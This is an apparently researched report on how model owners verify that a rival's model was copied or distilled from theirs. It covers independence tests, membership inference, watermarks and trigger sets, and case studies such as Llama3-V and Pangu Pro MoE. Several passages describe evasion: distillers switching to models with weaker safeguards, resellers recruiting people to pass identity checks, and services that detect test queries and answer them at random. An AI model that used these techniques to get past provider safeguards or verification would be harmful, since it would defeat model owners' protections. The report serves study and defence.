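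OpenAI also announced, on 30 September, that it had disrupted a campaign, first observed in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. In November it reported that extraction attempts in its own tests succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54 per cent with GPT-6 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O'Shei objects that legitimate users pay for this reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

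Distillers can respond to safeguards by switching to another model. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of its Fable model, gave up when the safeguards made this harder, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. According to Lawfare, resellers' agents also get around identity checks by travelling to low-income countries and recruiting real people to complete verification in person. The provider would then have the recruit's name instead of the actual user's.

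## When a suspect model counts as derived from the original

Account records can show that a rival queried the owner's model, but to prove plagiarism the owner must also show that the rival's model was derived from it. Threat models define derivation differently. Nearly all count a stolen model that the thief has retrained. Some also count a model trained on the original's outputs, while others don't. Most are poorly suited to cases where two models were built from the same public starting point.

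### How the suspect model can relate to the original

The model behind the vehicle classifier's rival could be any of the following:

- an exact copy, with the same weights (θ′ = θ)
- an altered copy, which starts from the original's weights and changes them
- a surrogate, which starts from other weights and learns from the original's answers
- a sibling, made without the original's weights or answers but from the same public base model or training data
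- an unrelated model, which shares none of these things

A sibling counts as an independent model in a plagiarism accusation because its maker took nothing from the owner, even though its weights may closely resemble the original's.

Someone who has the weights can fine-tune, prune or quantise them. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. Another option is merging, which averages the weights of several models of the same shape:

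θ′ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

A merged model has several parents, each contributing a share. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) estimated these shares from small samples of the weights. For Monarch-7B, a merge whose author had published the recipe, their estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with true shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. A definition of derivation also needs a minimum share, since the owner of a model that made up 2 per cent of a merge could otherwise claim the whole merge.

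The classes are hard to separate in practice. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool labelled one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 a quantised copy, because the fine-tuning had barely changed the weights. A result of "no match" does not prove independence either, since the tool gave that result for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had built it from an existing model by increasing the number of layers from 32 to 48.

A model can also derive from two originals, starting with the weights of one and training on the answers of another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents a fingerprint for language models, lists this model under distillation but names Qwen as the original to look for. Comparing weights could connect the model to Qwen, but it would not reveal that the model was trained on R1's answers.

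### Testing whether a model is independent

A verifier can test the accusation against the null hypothesis, H₀, that the suspect model m′ is independent of the original model m. The verifier measures how similar the two models are and estimates the p-value, which is the probability that an independent model would be at least as similar. If the p-value is very small, the verifier rejects H₀.

One way to estimate it is to measure n innocent comparison models in the same way. If k of them resemble the original at least as closely as the suspect does, then

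p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

This works only if an innocent suspect would be no more likely than the comparison models to resemble the original.

Suppose the owner picks 100 photographs that the vehicle classifier mislabels, and the rival's service gives the same wrong label for 40 of them. The owner trains 19 other classifiers from random weights, and none repeats more than 20 of the mistakes. Then p = 1/20, or 5 per cent, which suggests copying. The rival replies that both companies fine-tuned the same public image model. The owner now fine-tunes that public model 19 times on different photographs, and nine of the resulting classifiers repeat 40 or more of the mistakes. This time p = 10/20, or 50 per cent, although the rival's service still repeats the same 40 mistakes. Training more classifiers from random weights would have made the misleading p-value smaller.

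Comparison models should also go through the changes that the suspect may have made. Yang and Lai's benchmark of 154 image classifiers includes 63 positive models, which are the original, its altered copies and its surrogates, and 63 "mirror" models made the same way from an innocent model. When both groups were trained to resist deliberately misleading images, the copies matched Yang and Lai's fingerprint less often and the innocent models matched it more often. A threshold based on untreated innocent models would have missed the second effect. However, the innocent models were trained on a different half of the data, so the benchmark does not show how closely the fingerprint would match an honest rival's model trained on the same public pictures as the owner's.

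A verifier with access to both models' weights can sometimes do without comparison models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) defines two models as independent if their training started from separately drawn random weights. The test creates artificial copies of the models that would be just as likely as the real ones if the two were independent, then checks whether the real pair is unusually similar. Shuffling the units within a layer can produce such copies, because random starting weights favour no particular order. Under the method's assumptions about architecture and training, the p-values are exact whatever the training data. The test identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models.

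Under this definition, two models trained on the same data are independent if they started from different random weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) supports that choice with experiments in which models with different starting weights kept different fingerprints even after training on the same data in the same order. Two models fine-tuned from the same public base are not independent, because they share their starting weights. So if the verifier rejects H₀ for the vehicle classifier and its rival, the two are related, but the rival may have copied nothing from the owner.

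Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 13 models with documented parents and on 107 innocent pairs, and it wrongly flagged none of the 107. They did not count a fine-tuned version of Mistral 0.1 paired with Mistral 0.3 as innocent, because the two share ancestry. Excluding such pairs makes sense for a tool that traces ancestry, but a company accused of copying a sibling model would want to know the error rate on them.

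### Where published threat models draw the line

*AWM*, a fingerprint for language models, tests whether a developer trained a model from scratch or derived it from an existing one. A model still counts as derived after long further training, pruning or gaining the ability to process images. The weights connect the two models, so a surrogate with fresh weights would normally not count as derived.

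*VeriDIP* relies on the owner's private training data, which lets it cover both insiders who alter the weights and outsiders who extract a surrogate. Models tend to behave slightly differently on examples they were trained on, and a membership inference test uses this to guess whether a given example was in the training set. If the suspect model reveals too much about the owner's private examples, the verifier concludes that it is stolen. *VeriDIP* reports recognising every stolen copy in its tests, including the surrogates. For image classifiers, the verifier had to reveal fewer than five training examples to prove theft. The method assumes that the data are secret, so it might wrongly flag the model of a rival who had lawfully bought the same data and trained on it without using the owner's model.

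*Membership is Ownership* also uses membership inference, but its threat model covers only altered copies of stolen weights, not models retrained from scratch. The paper concerns diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The owner sets aside some of the training pictures as private evidence. The verifier adds noise to each one, has the suspect's model remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. This difference is usually smaller for pictures the model trained on.

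The verifier counts a picture as recognised if its error falls below a threshold that only one in 1,000 unseen pictures should pass. With 5,000 evidence pictures, an innocent model should recognise about five by chance. The verifier judges a model to be derived from the original if the p-value is below one in a million, which takes only 20 recognised pictures. The actual risk of a false accusation depends on how well the threshold fits innocent models. If one in 200 unseen pictures passed instead of one in 1,000, an innocent model would recognise about 25 pictures and usually be judged derived.

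There is also a second condition, which checks the owner rather than the suspect. The owner's model must reconstruct the evidence better than public reference models that never saw it. The measure is

d = |average difference in error| / standard deviation of the differences

and the owner needs d > 2 against every reference. Models trained from scratch passed easily, with values from 16.3 to 87.3. Models that the owner had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, scored only 2.36 to 2.65 against other models with the same base. Against a network with random weights they scored about 19. Anyone who picked only the random network as a reference would greatly overstate how distinctive the owner's model was.

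The main results for one owner's model, trained on CIFAR-10, show where the method stops working. An AUC of 1 means that the test separates training pictures from unseen ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model tested | AUC | Training pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 0.982 | 75.3% |
| Copy after ordinary fine-tuning | 0.981 | 75.4% |
| Copy after fine-tuning that reshapes its outputs | 0.982 | 75.5% |
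| Copy with small random changes to the weights | 0.981 | 74.4% |
| Copy with random changes ten times larger | 0.976 | 79.6% |
| Student distilled from the owner's model | 0.492 | 0.0% |

The researchers made the student by training a new network from scratch on 50,000 pictures generated with the stolen model. The verification procedure classified the student as not derived from the original. This is consistent with the threat model, which doesn't guarantee that distillation will be detected, but it means a thief who already has the weights can use distillation to avoid detection. The results do not include the quality of the student's pictures, which may be worse than the stolen model's.

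*VeriDIP*, however, recognised surrogates with the same general kind of evidence. This may be because its surrogates were classifiers, which can learn from the original's answers to pictures much like the private ones, while the diffusion student saw only newly generated pictures. The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

A watermark can more easily cover both copied models and models trained on the original's outputs. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) considers generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. The attacker is either an insider or hacker with a copy of the model, or an outsider who trains a surrogate on pictures from the owner's service. The owner's claim extends to "any model derived from it". Every picture the original generates carries a hidden string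 of bits, so the verifier needs only pictures from the suspect's model, and these may even come from social media.

Under H₀, the picture did not come from the owner's model, and each bit that the verifier reads has an even chance of matching the owner's string. With 100 bits, the probability that at least 74 match is

P = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed from k = 74 to 100 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. No comparison models are needed if the owner picked the string at random, because an innocent picture can then match it only by luck.

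A surrogate can inherit this mark by learning to imitate marked pictures. Fei and colleagues report that earlier researchers put a mark in a generator's training pictures and then recovered it from the generator's output. An honest developer's model could therefore pick up the owner's mark from training pictures collected on the internet, if enough of them came from the owner's service. The mark would correctly show where the pictures came from, but not whether the developer had set out to copy the model.

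### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V on 29 May 2024 and presented it as a new language model that could also interpret images. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, had the same capabilities. Both models were built on Meta's public Llama 3, so some resemblance between their weights would have been expected even without copying.

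A Hugging Face user called pzc163 then accused the project of copying MiniCPM in a discussion thread on the site. The two projects had the same structure and configuration, and much of the code differed only in its formatting and variable names. Llama3-V also used MiniCPM's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had added. One of Llama3-V's authors replied that the tokenizer came from an earlier MiniCPM model, but pzc163 pointed out that the earlier model's tokenizer file was different. According to pzc163, Llama3-V's authors also deleted questions about the copying from their GitHub page.

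Shared code and a shared tokenizer do not prove that anyone copied the weights. The MiniCPM team replied in pzc163's discussion thread with better evidence. Llama3-V's weights ran correctly with MiniCPM's code after the team renamed the parameters. Llama3-V could also read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips. MiniCPM had learned to do this from scans that the team had made and labelled itself but not yet released.

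The team gave 1,000 of these images to several models based on Llama 3. MiniCPM and Llama3-V gave the same answer for 87 per cent of them, and no other two models agreed on any. MiniCPM got 236 images wrong and Llama3-V got 194 wrong, including 182 that both got wrong. Both models were therefore right on 752 images, so about 118 of their 870 matching answers were identical mistakes.

The other Llama 3 models were good comparisons because they had the same public base, so their failure made it unlikely that the ability came from the base. The training images had not been released, which ruled out the usual explanation that both teams had used the same public data. A surrogate trained on MiniCPM's answers might have learned to read the characters, but that would not easily explain why its weights fitted MiniCPM's code. The team also found that adding random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced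 a model whose results were nearly identical to Llama3-V's.

ModelBest confirmed the bamboo-character result on 2 June, according to China Daily. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that the two students apologised the next day and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. They said the third author had written the code and given them no proof that it was original, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code of China's Model*. The team withdrew the model.

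The students' apology was narrower than the accusation. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes them saying "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, which concerns the design rather than the weights. The evidence that the weights were copied therefore comes more from the MiniCPM team's tests than from the apology. The MiniCPM team posted a copy of the withdrawn model so that others could repeat the tests.

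### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In the group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues proposed that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary network into a mixture of experts and then continues training. A mixture of experts has many interchangeable sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token.

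Each layer of such a model has four matrices of attention weights, called query, key, value and output. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how spread out they are. Doing this for every layer gives a curve for each type of matrix:

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L), where σₗ is the standard deviation in layer l

On a common scale, Pangu's curves correlated with Qwen's at 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. A correlation of 1 would mean that the curves had exactly the same shape.

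Yoon and colleagues also examined models with known histories. The curves stayed similar when developers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and when Alibaba upcycled one of its own. Among twelve models from various families, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen also had similar curves for their feed-forward layers, which process the output of the attention layers. The two models had different tokenizers, and the researchers could only guess that this was because Huawei had replaced some of the token weights.

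The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the comparison models. Correlations between different Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so Pangu's 0.927 is far above the typical pair but only just above the most similar Qwen models. Those models may be related to one another, so it isn't clear that they count as independent comparisons. With only ten models besides Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the ranking formula cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or 9 per cent. The size of the gap is more informative than the ranking, but estimating a reliable probability from it would require many more models that are known to be independent.

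Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values for their correlations, but the standard p-value tests whether the true correlation is zero, and ordinary pairs of models correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. For two models with 48 layers each, a correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.0003, even if neither team copied anything.

The accusers' second piece of evidence was that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). This suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but developers often reuse code to run a model with entirely different weights.

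Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the company said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked any open-source components. Huawei's explanation would account for the copyright notice but not for the correlation.

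The accusers' analysis disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that the dispute had taken place in the press, with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis. They also said that people had argued over the 0.927 figure for days before seeing it next to the scores of unrelated models. The public evidence makes shared ancestry plausible, but it doesn't rule out innocent explanations as thoroughly as the bamboo characters did for Llama3-V.

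### The same relation with and without permission

If Huawei did start from Qwen's weights, it would not have needed to steal them, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence allows anyone to modify the model and sell the result if they keep the required notices. The complaint would be that Huawei had left out notices and falsely claimed to have trained the model from scratch. MiniCPM was also open source, and the students apologised for failing to credit it.

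An open licence changes what a developer may do with a model's weights, but it has no effect on the weights themselves. If a licensed customer and a thief fine-tune the same file on the same data with the same settings, both get the same new weights, apart from small differences in the arithmetic. No test of the two models could show which developer had permission. Bin Adil and Aamir demonstrated that their tool recognises derivation using openly published fine-tunes and official releases. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models, none of which was a case of plagiarism.

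Missing credit is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research finding that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face do not state what they were built from. Their tool reports a contradiction only when a developer has named a parent model and the weights indicate a different one. *AttnDiff* warns that inaccurate attribution could lead to unjustified legal accusations against legitimate open-source developers. An accurate match can also lead to an unjustified accusation if the accuser does not check whether the licence allows the reuse.

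A model can be a permitted derivative of one original and an unauthorised copy of another. Miqu, for example, was a licensed derivative of Meta's Llama 2 but a leaked copy of Mistral's model. To tell the two relations apart, a verifier would need the licence, the release dates and a record of who received which file.

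## What the owner can observe of the suspect service

The accusers of Llama3-V and Pangu Pro MoE could download the suspect models and compare their weights. An owner who suspects a prediction service usually has less access. The service may return a probability for each possible answer or just the answer, and sometimes the owner has only text or pictures that someone posted online. Less access leaves fewer tests to choose from, and the suspect can interfere with most of them.

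### Weights

A verifier with both models' weights can use the tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to check whether the models started training from separate random weights. The main test relies on the order of the units in each layer. Two separately trained models may both develop a unit that responds to dates, for example, but probably in different positions. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights but not their order.

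The verifier pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity. If a layer has h units and d is the difference in position between two paired units, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Suppose a layer has four units. If they pair with units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the other model, every d is 0 and r = 1. If they pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, then Σd² = 10 and r = 0. Four units would pair in order by chance once in 24 tries, but real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all layers.

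All 69 related pairs among the test's 21 public models had extremely small p-values. One of the models was Llemma, which its developers made by training a version of Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens. The test also linked Miqu to Llama 2, as Mensch's account implied, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Two other models of the same size and design had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

The p-values are exact if the models have the same architecture, the starting weights are equally likely under any reordering of the units, and training treats units the same regardless of position. Only one of the two models has to meet the last two conditions, so an owner who knows how their own model was trained can rely on a small p-value without trusting the suspect.

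A large p-value is less reliable, because a suspect can reorder the units without changing the model's answers. A second test deals with this in the many language models where each unit has two sets of incoming weights. Anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both sets in the same way, so the verifier pairs the two models' units twice, once with each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for 141 pairs of independent models were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It still linked Vicuna to Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of 32 layers with a newly trained layer twice as wide.

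The second test also works on models with different architectures and can show which parts they share. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Neither test shows which of two models came first, and a surrogate with its own random starting weights counts as independent under both.

### Output probabilities

Comparing two models' output probabilities directly can be misleading. In the same experiments, the next-token probabilities of Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some separately trained models did. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes services that reveal token probabilities as a practically important but largely unexplored setting.

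A better approach is to look for something that only the owner's training run could have produced. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, so a copy should give slightly higher probabilities to passages that came late in the original's training. An independent model should not show this pattern even if it was trained on the same passages, because developers normally shuffle their data and the order would differ.

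The owner gets the suspect model's probability for each of n training passages and calculates the rank correlation, ρ, between these probabilities and the passages' positions in training. For small correlations, the strength of the evidence is roughly

t ≈ ρ√n

In Kuditipudi and colleagues' tests, ρ was usually between 0.001 and 0.1. If ρ is 0.01, 10,000 passages give t = 1, which an independent model would reach about 16 per cent of the time. A million passages give t = 10, which an independent model would almost never reach by chance. The owner needs only about a tenth as many passages if they use an independent reference model to account for some passages being easier to predict than others.

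Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that developers had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families. The test gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from fine-tunes that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that Pythia's documentation lists the wrong version of the training data for one model.

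This test suits an owner whose rival may have lawfully bought the same data, which could mislead VeriDIP's membership test. It could also help when both companies started from the same public model. Both companies' models would be linked to the order of the public model's original training data, but the rival would have no reason to use the same order as the owner in later training. Kuditipudi and colleagues say the test can use any training phase in which the data was shuffled, but fine-tuning often involves far fewer passages than the original training, which would leave the owner with less evidence.

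A suspect can make the test harder by hiding the probabilities. The owner can then estimate them from the tokens the service generates, and Kuditipudi and colleagues still obtained low p-values when they simulated this. The owner must also have recorded the training order, and an outside verifier has to see at least part of it. Because owners may not want to reveal their data, the researchers suggest disclosing only the order of a harmless part, such as Wikipedia articles.

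### Final labels

A service that returns only labels still allows the trigger-set test. Suppose the vehicle classifier has ten labels, and its owner has trained it to give secret answers to 30 odd pictures. The rival's service gives the secret answer for 15 of them. If an innocent model would match each answer with probability 0.1, independently of the others, it should match about three, and the chance of 15 or more is

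P = Σ C(30, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 15 to 30 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

or about 3.6 in 100 million.

The calculation fails if an innocent model's matches tend to occur together. In every row of this table, the model still has a 10 per cent chance of matching any one picture:

| How the 30 matches are related | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|
| All independent | 3.6 in 100 million |
| Six groups of five, where each group matches completely or not at all | 1.6 in 100 |
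| All match or none do | 10 in 100 |

The second row might apply if the owner used five similar versions of each of six pictures. Fifteen matches would then count as only three successes out of six. The third row might apply if every picture had the same added mark and the same secret answer, as in the IBM example where marked cars become airplanes. If one in ten innocent classifiers happened to associate that mark with airplanes, the test would wrongly flag a tenth of them.

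The 10 per cent figure may also be wrong. If the chance of matching each picture were 30 per cent, an innocent model would reach 15 matches 1.7 per cent of the time, even if the matches were independent. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) found that the rate at which unmarked models gave the assigned answers depended on the pattern added to the pictures. Choosing the pattern's position carefully cut the rate by up to a factor of ten.

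*DeepTracer* (2025) uses the binomial formula to estimate how often another person's samples would trigger its watermark by accident. The calculation covers 2,000 samples that share one target label, assumes each has a 10 per cent chance of matching, and counts a match rate of 20 per cent as success. A model that happened to give the target label to a quarter of such samples would pass almost every time, and using more samples would make this more certain.

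An owner can avoid the problem by drawing each secret answer separately at random from the ten labels. If an innocent model labels all 30 pictures "bus", the number of matches then depends only on how often the owner drew "bus", so the formula is correct again. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. The owner has to fix the answers before seeing the suspect's model, and can publish a dated cryptographic commitment to prove it.

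Poursiami and colleagues tested lightweight classifiers that compare inputs with a stored pattern for each label, with ordinary neural networks for comparison. For each of four datasets, they ran 36,000 tests on models without the watermark in question. With 50 triggers and ten labels, the formula predicted that 0.029 per cent of these tests would produce 14 or more matches. For two image datasets, the actual rates were 0.014 and 0.042 per cent, or about five and 15 false alarms where the formula predicted ten. The experiment is too small to check a probability of 3.6 in 100 million, which relies on the formula and on the owner having drawn the answers properly.

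A suspect model that fails a trigger test may still have been copied from the owner's. When Poursiami and colleagues trained surrogates on a marked model's answers to ordinary inputs, the surrogates learned much of the task but not a verifiable watermark. *DAWN* (2019) tries to solve this by putting the watermark in the answers themselves. The owner's service deliberately gives wrong answers to a small, secret selection of each customer's queries, and a surrogate trained on those answers tends to learn the mistakes. Because each customer sees different mistakes, a match can also identify the account that collected the answers, but honest customers get wrong answers too.

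Label evidence is stronger when a model has more labels, because a random match is less likely. *DAWN* calculates that with 256 labels and 70 triggers, even 14 matches would have a probability below 2⁻⁶⁴. This again assumes random matches, and *DAWN* warns that an accuser could invalidate the calculation by choosing inputs after seeing the suspect model's answers to them.

### Text answers

A chatbot can express the same answer in many ways, so its replies are harder to compare than a classifier's labels. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) says black-box fingerprints of language models are less reliable than white-box ones because outputs vary more than weights.

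Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, reduce this variation by asking multiple-choice questions. They start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and select 40 that meet three conditions:

- the original model keeps choosing the same option when the order of the options changes
- it strongly prefers that option to the others
- the option is wrong, and an unrelated model rarely chooses it

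The verifier asks the suspect 40 carefully selected multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four different orders, for a total of 160 queries. The score is the share of replies that match the original model's choice. In one example, a model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched on ten. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the two models matched on 32 and 21. Careful selection therefore excluded many questions that unrelated models would answer the same way.

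Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. It detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. Its AUC was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect score. Four earlier methods, including the one from *Reading Between the Lines*, scored between 0.516 and 0.665. The method still detected 93.5 per cent of related pairs in a separate test of 91 deployed versions with changes to instructions, retrieval and other settings.

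The comparison depends partly on how the verifier formats the text it sends to the models. Several earlier methods performed badly when the original received plain text but the suspect received the same text in a chat format. When both received plain text, one earlier method had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965), but Stemma still detected more related pairs at the 1 per cent threshold.

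The 1 per cent figure comes from only 672 unrelated pairs, so it represents six or seven false alarms. The same models appear in many of the pairs, so the results are not fully independent. If the actual false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, an owner who screens 1,000 innocent services would expect to flag about ten.

Stemma also counts two models as related if they belong to the same family, so a high score cannot distinguish a copy of the owner's fine-tuned model from a sibling fine-tuned from the same public base. Zhang and colleagues say the score should not be the sole basis for an accusation. They also assume that the suspect does not recognise the test questions or alter the answers to them. A suspect who knew that the questions came mainly from MMLU could change the model's answers to similar questions.

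### Text found in circulation

An owner may suspect that a social media account is using their model but know of no service to query. Kuditipudi and colleagues adapted their training-order test to this situation in two ways.

The method that needs less computation looks for eight-token phrases that appear in both the suspect text and the owner's training data. If the text came from the owner's model or a derivative, more of these phrases should come from data used late in training. The effect is weak, so detecting it takes a lot of text. For text from an unaltered model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.00026 with 19.2 million. A few posts would not be enough, though the method might help estimate how much of a whole platform's text came from the model.

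The other method needs less text but more computing power. The owner repeats the end of the original training run several times, each time with the data in a new order, and measures how probable each version finds the suspect text. If L₀ is the original's score, and L̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the retrained versions' scores, then

z = (L₀ − L̄) / s

A large z suggests that the text came from the original rather than from another model trained on the same data. With very small models trained on simple stories, 320 tokens were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001. With the seven-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. The middle half of those p-values ranged from about 0.000001 to 0.06, partly because the researchers had only two models for comparison. In the small models, the test lost its power after fine-tuning on about 1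 per cent as many documents as the original training run used.

Even a clear result shows only where the text came from. The person who posted it may have paid for the owner's service and copied the answer, so there may be no derived model. Fei and colleagues' watermark for image generators has the same limitation, because a marked picture on social media could have come from either the original generator or a copy of it. To show that a rival is running a derived model, the owner also needs evidence connecting the text to the rival's service.

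### Suspects who resist testing

The results so far mostly assume that the suspect treats the verifier like any other customer. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) questioned this assumption soon after the first black-box watermarks appeared. A suspect could use a second program to recognise test inputs and answer them randomly, or combine several models and return the majority's answer, so that the unmarked models outvote the marked one. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls this watermark invalidation, because the watermark stays in the model but the verifier can no longer use it.

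Suppose the rival's classifier is an exact copy that would give all 30 secret answers, but the rival detects 85 per cent of the trigger pictures and answers those at random. The expected number of matches is

30 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 7

An innocent model would match seven or more about 2.6 per cent of the time, so the evidence has gone from overwhelming to weak.

The detector's mistakes also affect the rival's customers. If it wrongly flagged 15 per cent of ordinary photographs and the service answered those at random, accuracy would fall from 90 per cent to about 78 per cent. Refusing to answer would avoid these errors, but a service that rejected only the trigger pictures could look suspicious. An innocent service might also reject strange inputs, so refusals alone would be weak evidence of plagiarism.

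In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), detectors recognised trigger inputs with at least 85 per cent accuracy for 38 of 55 watermarked models. Only three of the 11 watermarking studies the paper examined had considered suspects who use such detection to evade a watermark test. High success rates in other watermarking papers may therefore apply only to suspects who do not try to evade the test.

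*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the suspect has the weights, knows how the fingerprinting method works and can change the model or its outputs. The suspect does not know the owner's secret choices and has no other model of equal quality, since a suspect with one would have little need to steal the owner's. The suspect must also keep the service useful to customers.

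Under these assumptions, Nasery and colleagues evaded every query for eight of the ten language-model fingerprints they tested. For the other two, 94 and 65 per cent of the queries failed to identify the model. Some methods required an exact reply, so small changes in wording broke them. Others used queries that looked unlike anything a customer would write. A verifier can accept a wider range of replies, but more innocent models will then match.

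Query limits also affect which tests are possible. *VeriDIP* assumes a verifier with limited access because heavy querying may alert the suspect, who can then refuse to answer or return random replies. It criticises dataset inference, an ownership test that measures how much an input must change before the model changes its answer. That test uses about 1,500 queries per data point.

| Test | What the verifier needs from the suspect |
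|---|---|
| Trigger set in Poursiami and colleagues' experiments | 50 labels |
| Stemma | 160 multiple-choice answers |
| Dataset inference with ten data points | about 15,000 answers |
| Training-order test on fine-tuned Pythia models | probabilities for about 100,000 tokens |
| Training-order test on fine-tuned OLMo models | probabilities for about 5 million tokens |

A small test is not necessarily harder to notice, because 50 pictures of meaningless shapes may stand out more than thousands of ordinary photographs. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) uses a few ordinary-looking queries to check whether a cloud provider has altered the model it is supposed to be running. It detected every alteration in its tests with fewer than ten queries. An ownership test must instead recognise the model even after the suspect has altered it, but queries that look like a customer's could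 also help there.

### Disagreement over access

The IBM group assumed in 2018 that a suspect would not reveal the details of a plagiarised model, and many later researchers have assumed much the same. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, object that access depends on institutions as well as the suspect's willingness. They propose an arbitration body that would register every commercial model under a checksum of its weight file. In a dispute, the body could demand the file with that checksum and run a white-box test.

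*MOVE*, the later version of this work, adds a black-box test as a first inspection before official arbitration. Even a result too weak to settle the case could therefore help an owner reach arbitration.

A registry would still have to check that the service runs the registered file. A suspect could register an independent model and run a stolen one, and the registered file would match its identifier. The registry would need to send the same inputs to the file and the service, ideally without warning, and compare the answers. Even then, a service could pass if it relayed only selected customers' requests to another model. The proposal gives MD5 as an example of an identifier, but cryptographers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a real registry would need a stronger identifier.

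*MOVE* also rejects watermark tests that use only labels. It says that a watermark should be harmless, meaning that the marked model should behave like one trained without the mark. A trigger that forces a particular answer is a weakness that someone else might discover and exploit. But if the marked and unmarked models gave every input the same label, nobody could distinguish them by labels alone. *MOVE* therefore requires at least the output probabilities, which can differ even when the labels agree.

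This argument is sound if harmlessness means identical labels on all inputs. An owner might accept a few wrong labels on strange pictures that no customer would send, although the security risk would remain. The argument also does not apply to fingerprints such as Stemma, which use mistakes the model already makes.

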